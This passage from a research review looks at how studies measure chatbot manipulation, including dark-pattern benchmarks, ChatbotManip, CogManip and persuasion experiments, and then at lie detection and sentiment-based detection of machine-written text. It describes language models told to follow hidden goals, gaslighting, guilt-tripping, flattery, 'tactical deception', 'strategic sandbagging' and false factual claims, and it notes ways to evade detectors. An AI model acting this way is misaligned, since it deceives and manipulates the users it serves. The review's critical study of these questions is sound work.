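| Sneaking | Changes the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42 to 0.56 |
| User retention | Tries to create a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62 to 0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Produces dangerous or harmful content | 55% | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presents itself as a person | 35% | 0.64 to 0.75 |
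| Brand bias | Favours its maker's products | 29% | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bends the truth to agree with the user | 13% | 0.27 to 0.73 |

The rates averaged 48 percent, ranging from 30 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. They depend a good deal on the judging. Under another set of labels in the paper's appendix, the rate is 16 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

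A high score also doesn't always mean that a chatbot manipulated anyone. In one user retention prompt, someone who has had a terrible day writes "i could really use a friend right now". A warm reply would probably count as a dark pattern, even though the user asked for warmth. The harmful generation category includes writing a misleading essay on request, which may harm other people but doesn't manipulate the user.

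### From persuasion to manipulation

In *ChatbotManip*, Contro, Deol and colleagues (2025) studied how chatbots behave when they have something to sell or a view to promote. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B write both the chatbot's messages and a fictional user's replies in conversations about shopping, personal decisions, referendums and controversial opinions. In one scenario, an airport assistant uses guilt to sell a family faster security screening.

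Some prompts told the model to use one of seven tactics from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on manipulation. Others told it only to be persuasive or to be helpful. Seven people then rated 553 conversations. They saw manipulation in 84 percent of the conversations with a prescribed tactic, 75 percent of the persuasive ones and 10 percent of the helpful ones.

The figure for persuasive conversations matters most, because a company might well tell its chatbot to be persuasive without meaning it to manipulate anyone. The most common tactic in those conversations was gaslighting, at 56 percent. Contro and colleagues define gaslighting as making people doubt their own judgement so that they rely more on the manipulator's advice. This definition is loose, because a good counterargument can also make people doubt their judgement.

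The researchers then tested whether software could reproduce the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given only definitions of the tactics, did best overall.

| Tactic | Agreement between people (alpha) | Gemini's precision | Gemini's recall | Gemini's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any manipulation | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Peer pressure | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Gaslighting | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
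| Exaggerating a fear | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Guilt-tripping | 0.23 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Negging (undermining self-esteem) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Pressure to return a favour | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Emotional blackmail | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

An F1 of 0.91 for manipulation in general is good, but a program that flagged every conversation would score roughly 0.8, because about two thirds of the ratings were for manipulative conversations. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on the ratings scored 0.81, only slightly better than flagging everything.

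Gemini was much worse at naming the tactic, but the people often disagreed too, especially about negging and guilt-tripping. Gemini found 91 percent of the fear cases, but more than half of its fear flags were wrong. It seems to have flagged most messages that could frighten someone, whether or not they exaggerated the danger.

### CogManip and its judge

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models of any of these studies. Its 1,000 scenarios cover emotional support, borderline rule-breaking, civic issues, shopping and life planning. In each scenario, one of 13 models played an assistant for four turns while GPT-4o played the user. GPT-4o was also the judge, scoring each of 15 tactics from 0 to 10, for a maximum total of 150.

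Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 had average totals above 30, significantly higher than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower, although users rate its general ability about as highly as theirs. The judge mostly reported excessive flattery and empathy, "tactical deception" (claiming to share the user's goals while pursuing others) and "strategic sandbagging" (hiding a preference behind apparent neutrality). It never found an assistant flatly denying the user's experience or defending an error after the user pointed it out.

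These scores don't measure how often the models manipulate people in normal use, because the researchers gave every assistant a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses, and told it never to mention that it was guiding the user. An assistant that followed these instructions would nearly meet the definitions of tactical deception and strategic sandbagging before saying anything emotional.

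The judge's instructions raise the scores further. Under them, one extra empathetic sentence or a seemingly neutral suggestion can be manipulation. They include the line "Do not give 0 lightly!" and a request to identify as many strategies as possible in each turn. The sample answer lists four strategies for the first turn alone. A judge with these instructions is likely to give points for ordinary kindness, so a total of 30 doesn't measure the absolute amount of manipulation.

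The ranking would still be useful if the instructions raised every model's score equally. But the judge also reads the reasoning each assistant writes before replying, and longer reasoning gives it more to find. GPT-5.4 wrote the shortest reasoning of the 13 models, while Kimi K2.6 wrote more than three times as much. Length can't explain the whole ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the most and was not among the top four.

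A follow-up experiment gives another reason to doubt the judge. When the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for creating dependency and emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points, but its scores for tactical deception and strategic sandbagging rose. Yue and colleagues suggest that the model's wording was more cautious. The judge may have mistaken honest neutrality for concealment. Rescoring the same conversations with a neutral judge prompt would help show how much the prompt matters, but the researchers report no such test.

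Yue and colleagues compared the judge with 14 people, who rated 1,680 conversations. After adjusting for how harshly each person scored, the correlation was 0.459, so the judge's scores account for only about 21 percent of the variation in people's scores. Yue and colleagues take this as support for the judge's reliability. The correlation shows that the two sets of scores partly reflect the same things, but it is too weak to justify trusting the judge's score for any one conversation.

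The study also reports that simulated users kept less of their independence when manipulation scores were higher, with a correlation of -0.89. The same judge scored both, and the prompt for the simulated user gave it a 30 to 60 percent chance of wavering whenever the assistant targeted a weakness. The result is therefore weak evidence of how real people would respond.

### Does sentiment help to find a tactic?

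None of these studies tests whether adding sentiment scores improves a detector of manipulative chatbots. Wang and colleagues came closest by running an emotion classifier on their film dialogues. Manipulative and harmless dialogues had similar distributions of emotions, with joy and anger the most common in both, so a dialogue's main emotion was not enough to identify it as manipulative. However, the classifier gave each dialogue a single label, which mixes the manipulator's emotions with the victim's. Scoring each speaker separately might reveal more, such as one person becoming cheerful as the other becomes afraid.

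Researchers who study propaganda have used emotion scores more directly. SemEval, a series of contests in which teams test their software on the same labelled texts, included a 2020 task on identifying 14 propaganda techniques in passages from news articles. The techniques included loaded language (emotionally charged wording) and appeals to fear. A 2024 task covered persuasion techniques in memes, where the picture can make an innocent caption threatening. One entry to the news task, *SocCogCom at SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), scored each sentence for overall sentiment and for the intensity of joy, anger, fear and sadness.

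*Interpretable Propaganda Detection in News Articles* (2021) measures how much each kind of information contributes to a detector that separates propaganda from other sentences, by removing one kind at a time. Every kind improved the results, but sentence structure helped most, partly because some techniques, such as casting doubt, need a particular kind of sentence. The paper suggests that sentiment is useful for detecting techniques such as loaded language.

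That makes sense, because loaded language is emotional wording, and a program can find much of the evidence in the words themselves. For an appeal to fear, sentiment analysis can at best flag frightening passages for a closer look, because a false warning can sound just like a true one, as with the two messages about the mole.

A detector could combine the two approaches by using sentiment to select emotional passages and a language model to decide whether each contains a tactic. *ExTax* (2026), a disinformation detector, asks a model directly whether a text manipulates fear, anger, hope, anxiety or sadness. Filtering by sentiment first would leave the language model fewer passages to check, but it could discard messages such as the companion app's "I want to say one more thing" before the model checked them.

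## Can emotional signals reveal a lie or a machine author?

Emotional wording is a poor guide to manipulative tactics, but researchers have also used emotion to look for lies and machine-written text. Lie detectors search for feelings that a speaker fails to hide, while some detectors of machine-written text search for unusually even emotion.

### Do feelings leak out of liars?

A liar may fear being caught, feel guilty or enjoy fooling someone. Emotional lie detection assumes that such feelings leak into the face, voice or words. According to *Catching a Liar Through Facial Expression of Fear*, supporters of this "leakage theory" apply it to high-stakes lies, which can have serious consequences for the liar. They pay special attention to microexpressions, facial movements that last between 1/25 and 1/5 of a second.

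Emotional signals can reveal a lie only if lying causes an emotion that honest people in the same situation don't show. But an innocent suspect may be just as frightened as a guilty one. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of earlier studies), gives this worry some support, since it found that people appear deceptive when they are motivated to be believed.

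The same analysis covers 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without training or equipment. They were right 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They recognised 61 percent of true statements but only 47 percent of lies, so they tended to believe people.

Seeing the speaker doesn't seem to help people detect lies. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* cites a meta-analysis in which accuracy was 63 percent for people who could only hear the speaker, 52 percent for those who could only see the speaker, and 56 percent for those who could do both. The listeners' advantage may come from the words rather than any emotion in the voice.

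*I Told You So!* summarises a 2003 analysis of 158 possible cues to lying. Nearly three quarters had no relationship to deception, and most of the others were weak. Liars tended to give fewer details and contradict themselves more, but neither is an emotional signal. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* concludes that decades of research have produced no reliable non-verbal cue, and that the theory that microexpressions reveal lies has no scientific support. Even the weak cues may be partly a product of publication bias. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* describes simulations of what journals would contain if no cue revealed lies. With a slight bias towards publishing positive results, the simulated evidence looked the same as the real evidence.

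A detector that works from the face also has to identify the emotion correctly. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues argue in *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (2019) that smiles don't reliably show happiness, scowls anger, or frowns sadness. They reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, and the Association reports that they found typical studies miss much of the variety in how people express emotions in real life. In The Times' *Scientists frown at technology's ability to read facial expressions* (2019), Lisa Feldman Barrett estimated that people scowl about 25 percent of the time when they are angry. A detector that relied on scowls would miss anger about three times in four.

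Even professional actors don't use a fixed expression for each emotion. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 emotions, only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately reliable and specific expressions.

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analyses 45,231 videos of people's reactions and identifies 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguish emotional experiences. But a real pattern across thousands of videos can still be too weak to judge one person's face by.

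### Lie detectors trained on video

*Deception Detection using Real-life Trial Data* (Pérez-Rosas, Abouelenien and colleagues, 2015) introduced a collection of high-stakes lies and true statements that many later studies use. It has 121 clips of 56 people from court cases, averaging 28 seconds. The researchers used trial outcomes to decide who had lied. For example, they counted a defendant's denials as lies after a guilty verdict, and statements by exonerated people as true.

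Two people labelled the speakers' facial expressions and hand movements, and a classifier combined these labels with the words in the transcripts. It correctly classified 75.2 percent of the clips, compared with 53.7 to 59.5 percent for three people who watched the full videos. But a second type of classifier, given the same information, scored 50.4 percent, the same as classifying every clip as a lie.

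The researchers tested the classifier on each clip after training it on the other 120. Since there were about two clips per speaker, the training data often included another clip of the same person. The results therefore don't show how well the classifier would work on people who weren't in its training data.

Other researchers later reported accuracies as high as 99 percent on the same clips. Mambreyan and Punskaya, in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, found a simpler explanation for such results, which is that women lied more often than men in these clips. They trained software to guess only the speaker's sex, then labelled every woman a liar and every man truthful. This was right 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 57.4 percent for a classifier trained on the same video features to detect lies. The lie classifier did better at ranking lies above truths, so it may have learned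 something more than the speaker's sex. But on a dataset without this bias, leading methods did no better than chance.

The systematic review *Deception detection with machine learning* lists accuracies from 51 to 100 percent. Because the court clips are biased, a very high accuracy may reflect the dataset more than the detector. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) and *DecepGPT* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describe the main datasets.

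| Dataset | Clips | Speakers | Setting | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trial | 121 | 56 | Court cases | 50% |
| Bag-of-Lies | 325 | 35 | Laboratory | 50% |
| MU3D | 320 | 80 | Laboratory | 50% |
| Box of Lies | 1,049 | 26 | Game show | 82% |
| DOLOS | 1,675 | 213 | Game show | 54% |
| T4-Deception | 1,695 | 1,695 | Game show | 67% |

The larger datasets come from game shows, where a contestant caught lying loses very little. They are therefore a weak test of a theory about high-stakes lies.

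Zhu and colleagues ran a competition to test whether detectors trained on the first four datasets would work in a new setting. The first stage used 382 clips from DOLOS. In the second stage, the best of 18 teams reached 71.4 percent accuracy, and the next two reached 57.6 and 57.2 percent. The runner-up's F1 was only 0.08, which suggests that its detector caught hardly any lies and was accurate mainly because it called most clips truthful. The winning team turned measurements of facial muscles and estimated emotions into written descriptions. A language model then assessed the descriptions for signs such as mental effort and suppressed emotion.

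Huang and colleagues found that their detector was less accurate on datasets it had not been trained on. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, its accuracy was 73.2 percent on DOLOS, 63.5 percent on Bag-of-Lies and 61.3 percent on MU3D. When they trained it on two of these datasets and tested it on the third, accuracy fell to 63.5, 59.6 and 57.2 percent. *Multi-source Multimodal Progressive Domain Adaption for Audio-Visual Deception Detection* (2025) describes the same weakness in earlier systems.

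The T4-Deception clips come from American, German, Vietnamese and Bulgarian versions of *To Tell the Truth*, in which two of every three contestants pretend to be someone else. Huang and colleagues' detector averaged 62.6 percent accuracy when trained and tested on the same country, and 57.7 percent when tested on a different one. They interpret this modest drop as a sign that the detector generalises well. However, a program that always answered "lie" would score 66.7 percent, higher than the detector scored on any of the 16 pairings of training and test countries.

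### Why an AI speaker is different

None of these datasets includes an AI speaker, and leakage theory gives no reason to expect similar results for one. Software generates an animated salesperson's face and voice as instructed, so it can produce the same calm smile whether the quoted price is true or false.

Verbal cues, which are more promising for detecting human liars, may not work on language models either. A person who invents a story has to think of details and remember them later, which may be why liars give fewer. A language model can easily add a street name, a receipt number and the weather that day.

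A fraudster who speaks live through a synthetic face is a partial exception, because some of their real expression may come through if the software copies their movements. But people are poor at spotting lies even on an undisguised face, and the software may also distort the expression.

### Mismatched emotion in deepfakes

A deepfake is a recording in which AI has created or replaced someone's face or voice. One way to look for deepfakes is to estimate the emotion in the voice and face separately and treat a large difference as a sign of forgery. This method looks for editing mistakes and doesn't depend on the speaker feeling anything.

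Suppose a forger takes a video of a politician calmly thanking volunteers and adds a cloned voice shouting about betrayal. If the software changes only the lips, the eyes and forehead stay relaxed while the voice sounds furious, and a detector might pick up the mismatch. There would be less mismatch to detect in a face swap, which can keep an actor's original voice and expressions, or in a video whose generator produces a matching face and voice together.

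Genuine recordings can also look mismatched, because the speaker is sarcastic or because automatic measurements disagree, as they did on the parliamentary speech that Dietrich studied. To avoid flagging such recordings, a deepfake detector would have to ignore smaller mismatches, so it would miss more forgeries.

### Rewriting text in a flatter tone

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Sentiment Distribution Stability Analysis for Robust LLM-Generated Texts Detection*, proposed a way to detect machine-written text by measuring how much its sentiment changes when a language model rewrites it neutrally. They expect human writing to change more, because people vary the emotion in what they write, while a language model's text is already fairly even. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *DSIPA*, tested a later version of the method, which works in four steps:

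1. GPT-4 rewrites the text five times, following instructions such as "Rewrite this objectively and without emotion."
2. A classifier gives the original and each rewrite a probability of being negative, neutral and positive.
3. The program calculates how far each rewrite's probabilities have moved from the original's, then averages the five results.
4. If the average is below a threshold, the program labels the text machine-written. The researchers chose the threshold using a separate set of texts.

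If the original's three probabilities are p₁, p₂ and p₃ and a rewrite's are q₁, q₂ and q₃, then

shift = |log(p₁/q₁)| + |log(p₂/q₂)| + |log(p₃/q₃)|

The 2026 paper gives "Absolutely loved the dessert" probabilities of 0.05 for negative, 0.20 for neutral and 0.75 for positive. Suppose the rewrite is "The dessert was good", with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45 and 0.50. The shift is 0 + 0.81 + 0.41, or 1.22. The probabilities for a blander, machine-written review might move only from 0.05, 0.55 and 0.40 to 0.05, 0.60 and 0.35, a shift of 0.22. With a threshold of 0.7, the program would label the first review human and the second machine-written.

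A variant of the method adds two opposite edits, such as expanding the text and then shortening it, before comparing the result with the original. The 2025 paper compares both versions of the method with existing detectors on text from GPT-4.

| Kind of text | Better of the two versions (F1) | Best existing detector (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| News | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Student essays | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Restaurant and other reviews | 0.80 | 0.69 |
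| Abstracts of research papers | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Computer code | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The results for news and essays are poor, since flagging every text as machine-written gives an F1 of 0.67 if half of them are. The abstract also reports an average gain of over 16 percent on text from Gemini 1.5 Pro. That figure relies on a printed average of 71.65 for the new method, but the five scores behind it average 68.97, which reduces the gain to about 12 percent.

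The high score for computer code is odd, because code contains very little emotion. The researchers suggest that comments and variable names carry indirect emotional signals. GPT-4 may instead make fewer changes to any text that resembles its own writing, emotional or not. The sentiment scores would then indirectly measure how much the rewriting changed the text. Comparing them with a count of altered words would help distinguish the two explanations.

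The 2026 paper reports much higher scores, including an F1 of 0.89 on news. But Binoculars, an existing detector from another team, also improved, from 0.58 in the 2025 paper to 0.88 in the newer one, so the newer test was probably easier, perhaps because the texts were longer or came from a different model. The sentiment method's lead over Binoculars on news was still only about one percentage point.

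Longer passages are much easier to classify. On news written by GPT-5.2, F1 rose from 0.79 for passages of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) to 0.92 for 1,024. These figures are somewhat uncertain, because another test in the same paper gives 0.93 for news texts of only 200 tokens, while the length test gives 0.89 for 256. Li and colleagues acknowledge that very short texts are harder to classify, which matters for chatbots because a companion app's reply to a goodbye is often only a sentence or two.

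The method is also vulnerable to deliberate evasion. In the 2025 tests, software that altered individual words to fool the detectors cut the F1 score on news from 0.63 to 0.32, although most competing detectors lost more. In the 2026 tests, translating the text into Chinese and back lowered the score only from 0.89 to 0.84. An operator could also tell a chatbot to write with more varied emotion, and Li and colleagues expect detection to become harder as models learn to imitate human emotion.

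### Is AI writing less emotional?

The 2026 paper also measures how much polarity changes from one sentence to the next. The average change was about 0.31 in human texts and 0.15 in texts from GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. This fits the idea that AI writing is more even, but an even text can still be very emotional. For example, a hotel review that is full of praise in every sentence has a steady polarity, but a neutral rewrite would change it a lot.

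*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviewed 44 studies comparing AI and human writing. The studies that measured sentiment consistently found AI text more neutral, but disagreed about whether it was more positive or more negative. In one study, AI-generated news contained less fear and anger than human-written news. In another, AI-generated hotel reviews were more emotional than human-written ones.

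The kind of text probably explains part of this difference. News reports are supposed to be restrained, whereas a model asked for a hotel review may imitate the enthusiasm of the reviews it learned from. The choice of model also matters, since one study in the survey found that larger Llama models expressed more negative emotion.

These findings may not apply to current chatbots. More than half of the 44 studies used GPT-3.5, an old model, and 40 covered English. Only nine used more than one prompt, although Sahler and Jentzsch found that a single sentence in the prompt can change the emotion of an answer. A chatbot that an operator has told to sound lonely may write very differently from the neutral text in most of these comparisons.

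### Lies, machine authorship and manipulation

Whether a message is a lie, whether a machine wrote it and whether it is manipulative are separate questions.

| Message | Machine-written? | A lie? | Manipulative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dermatologist's true warning about a mole, drafted with a language model | Yes | No | No |
| "I'll be completely alone tonight if you go", from a man who really will be alone and wants his friend to feel guilty | No | No | Yes |
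| A contestant's invented story on a game show | No | Yes | No |
| A sales chatbot's invented melanoma scare | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The contestant's story is the least obvious case, because El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a form of manipulation. But everyone on a game show expects lies and has agreed to play, so detecting the contestant's lie doesn't show that anyone was manipulated.

Someone investigating a suspicious appeal for money therefore has to check its claims, find out who or what wrote it, and examine how it pressures the reader. Even if the charity is real and a volunteer wrote every word, the appeal may use guilt to stop people from thinking about whether they can afford to give.

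## Do emotional tactics explain how far AI changes people's minds?

An appeal full of guilt may raise less money than a list of statistics, so researchers have to measure both the tactics an AI system uses and the change in people's beliefs to find out whether emotional tactics explain its influence. Experiments that do so give mixed evidence that more manipulative pressure makes a chatbot more persuasive. In the largest of them, chatbots told to present facts and evidence were the most persuasive, although many of their claims were false. None of these experiments varied emotional tone by itself, so its contribution is still uncertain.

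### Nine experiments with Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. About a third of the participants talked to a model told to use manipulative cues, about a third talked to a model given only a covert goal, and the rest read cards.

The policy experiments asked people about proposals such as letting police use live facial recognition. Participants could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser or stake a small bonus on their choice. The health experiments offered two fictitious supplements, one stronger but riskier. Participants could ask to consult a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

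People rated their views on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who started on the opposite side from the AI counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or on the AI's side counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The researchers also had an LLM judge count their eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. To validate the judge, they collected 5,401 labels for 499 chatbot replies. The judge often disagreed with readers about borderline replies. The researchers counted cues only in policy conversations because they had validated the judge only on those.

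The counts in the paper's appendix give these percentages:

| Outcome | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy:** strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| **Finance:** strengthened belief | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Flipped belief | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Asked for an adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
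| Staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| **Health:** strengthened belief | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Flipped belief | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Asked for an adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Paid for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

On policy, the model used cues in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to and in 8.8 percent otherwise. If cues occurred independently, 84 percent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one in the group where the model was told to use them, compared with 37 percent in the other group. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

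The gap in flipped beliefs was between 3 and 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the extra cues could have had no effect or could have changed the minds of almost one person in ten.

In finance, however, instructing the model to manipulate strengthened more beliefs about investments. In health, it both strengthened and flipped more preferences about supplements. The instruction had no significant effect on behaviour in finance, health or policy. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, which fits the policy results. The number of cues the model used in finance and health is unknown, so those experiments can't directly test the relationship.

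In the health experiments, the difference may have had little to do with manipulation. Telling the chatbot to use cues may simply have made it a better conversation partner. Participants rated the covert-goal chatbot 2.78 out of 5 for being knowledgeable and 2.71 for being helpful, compared with 3.32 and 3.16 for the chatbot told to use cues. On policy, the two chatbots got almost identical ratings. The researchers suspect that safeguards on health topics made the model repetitive.

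### What the cards can and cannot isolate

The cards were also one-sided. A participant assigned to the case for facial recognition read six arguments for it, such as faster arrests and finding missing children. Comparing the AI with the cards therefore shows whether talking to a biased chatbot changes people's minds more or less than reading biased cards, and by how much.

The AI could have an advantage without manipulating anyone, because a chatbot can answer objections and hold people's attention for longer. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that talking to an AI was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. Much of the AI's advantage over cards could therefore come from the interactive format.

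The cards were also more persuasive in health than in finance. The health cards looked like reviews from a focus group ("Out cold in 15 minutes!") and strengthened the preferences of 58 percent of eligible readers. The finance cards, which imitated analysts' opinions, did so for only 17 percent. This affects the claim that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health. The chatbot told to use cues strengthened more preferences in health (59 percent) than in finance (49 percent), but in health it was compared with much more persuasive cards.

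No group discussed an unrelated topic or simply waited before giving a second rating, so the experiments can't show how many people would have changed their answers anyway.

### Differences between countries

Outcomes differed between countries on every measure in all three domains. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. British and American participants were more alike, with no significant difference in 7 of the 12 comparisons in the paper's table (9 of 14 according to its text). In the policy and health experiments, Indian participants were more likely to act, for example by signing a petition or paying for a trial, even though their beliefs strengthened less often.

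Akbulut and colleagues take this as a reason to test AI manipulation wherever companies will deploy a system. That is sensible advice, but these comparisons combine people who talked to the AI with people who read cards. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign petitions whatever they had just read. To show that the AI's influence varied by country, the researchers would have to compare the difference between the AI and card groups in each country.

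### Guilt that seems to backfire

Akbulut and colleagues also checked which cues occurred in the conversations that changed people's minds. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or take the action the model was steering them towards when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the model had disparaged an out-group or cast doubt on their surroundings, such as the news media. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of correlations they tested, so a few may be due to chance.

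The model chose when to use each cue and may have used guilt mainly on people who were already resisting, so we can't conclude that guilt backfires. A made-up example with 400 people shows how guilt can appear to backfire even when it persuades people. Suppose guilt makes everyone 5 percentage points more likely to change their mind, and the chatbot uses it on 20 percent of receptive people and 80 percent of resistant ones.

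| | Changed their mind after guilt | Changed their mind without guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Receptive people | 26 of 40 (65%) | 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Resistant people | 40 of 160 (25%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Everyone | 66 of 200 (33%) | 104 of 200 (52%) |

Guilt works on both kinds of people here, but overall it appears to lower the chance of success by 19 points.

Correlations between sentiment scores and persuasion have the same weakness. A chatbot may sound more negative because the user is arguing with it, or more cheerful because the user already agrees. The topic can also affect both sentiment and persuasion. Conversations about an unfamiliar disease may contain many fearful words, and they may change many minds because few people started with a firm opinion.

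### Hidden objectives in everyday decisions

In a smaller experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 233 people to one of three versions of GPT-4o. A neutral version tried to help them. A manipulative version had a hidden objective. Its instructions awarded it 100 points for steering the user to a particular harmful option, 50 for any other harmful option and none for the best one. A third version had the same objective plus a list of psychological tactics.

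Participants each considered three imaginary problems. The problems were financial, such as buying a fitness tracker, or emotional, such as a conflict with a close friend. Participants rated four options from 1 to 10 before and after talking to the chatbot for at least ten turns.

| Chatbot | Financial decisions that shifted for the worse | Emotional decisions that shifted for the worse |
|---|---|---|
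| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The hidden objective had a large effect, and adding the list of tactics made no detectable difference. But the sample was small, and for financial decisions the margin of error on the difference between the two manipulative versions is about 13 percentage points, even if each person's three decisions are treated as independent. The version without the list could also choose its own tactics and was instructed to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities, so the experiment provides little evidence about a chatbot that uses no tactics.

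The version with the list mostly used pleasant tactics or changed the subject, so software that searched its conversations for fear and guilt would find little. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8 percent of its replies used "pleasure induction" and 15.3 percent used charm, while only 5.1 percent used guilt. In the financial scenarios, false or exaggerated urgency accounted for 3 percent.

Most participants didn't notice the influence either. In written feedback on the financial scenarios, 13.2 percent of those who talked to the version without the list mentioned signs of it, compared with 28.9 percent for the version with the list. The list may have made the chatbot's influence slightly easier to notice, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the decisions were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by following bad advice.

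### Can software predict the change from a transcript?

If manipulative language were the main cause of belief change, a good detector should give higher scores to conversations that changed people's beliefs more. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,035 people in the US and UK. Participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing or what to do about loneliness. In some conversations the chatbot had a hidden incentive, either harmful (such as making the user dependent on it) or beneficial. Conversations with a harmful incentive made people about twice as likely to shift towards the harmful belief.

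The researchers then applied prompts from earlier detection studies to the transcripts. The verdicts from the MentalManip prompt had a correlation of -0.022 with the size of the belief change, which is effectively zero. The correlation was 0.039 for a prompt for judging courtroom manipulation. Only a general persuasiveness rating had a significant correlation, and it was weak, at 0.137.

A detector could identify manipulation accurately and still fail this test, because some manipulation doesn't work. The test also counted changes in either direction, so a person who became more sceptical of the chatbot's advice counted as much as one who accepted it. Ordinary variation in how people use a 100-point slider would weaken the correlations further.

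Shen and colleagues next asked four language models to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The models did much better than the detectors, so transcripts contain some information about who will change their mind. But a model can use anything in the transcript, including the user writing "good point", which shows that the person is persuaded but not why.

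The predictions were also poor in absolute terms. GPT-4o was off by 14.3 points on average. People's ratings changed by about 15.7 points on average, so predicting no change for everyone would have been almost as accurate as GPT-4o and more accurate than Llama-3.1-70B, which was off by 16.6 points. Giving the models each person's age, income and personality scores made no consistent difference.

### Many facts, not all of them true

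The best evidence about what makes a chatbot persuasive comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' study of 76,977 adults in the UK, which covered 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the models one of eight instructions. The basic one was to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to tell stories, to frame arguments around moral values, or to use "deep canvassing", in which campaigners ask people about their own experiences and listen without judging. Another was to concentrate on facts and evidence.

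The basic instruction moved opinions by 8.34 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The instruction to use facts was the most effective of the eight, moving opinions by 10.60 points, or 27 percent more than the basic instruction. Moral framing and deep canvassing were less effective than the basic instruction.

Instructions that led to more factual claims were generally more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.76, and each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of opinion change. The correlation is very uncertain because it is based on only eight instructions, and its plausible range is 0.05 to 0.99. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims by itself, and a model told to use evidence may also sound more confident or be better organised.

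The extra claims were often wrong. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from roughly 80 to 60 percent when researchers told it to deliver facts. With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other instructions. If the accuracy figures apply to that version, false claims rose from at most two to about ten in a typical conversation. True claims also increased, so the study can't show that the false ones were persuasive.

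*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. The chatbots relied on relevant facts and evidence, not sophisticated psychological techniques. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai's commentary on both studies, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, adds that discussing a US presidential candidate's policies was more effective than discussing their personality. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have made them more wary of emotional pressure.

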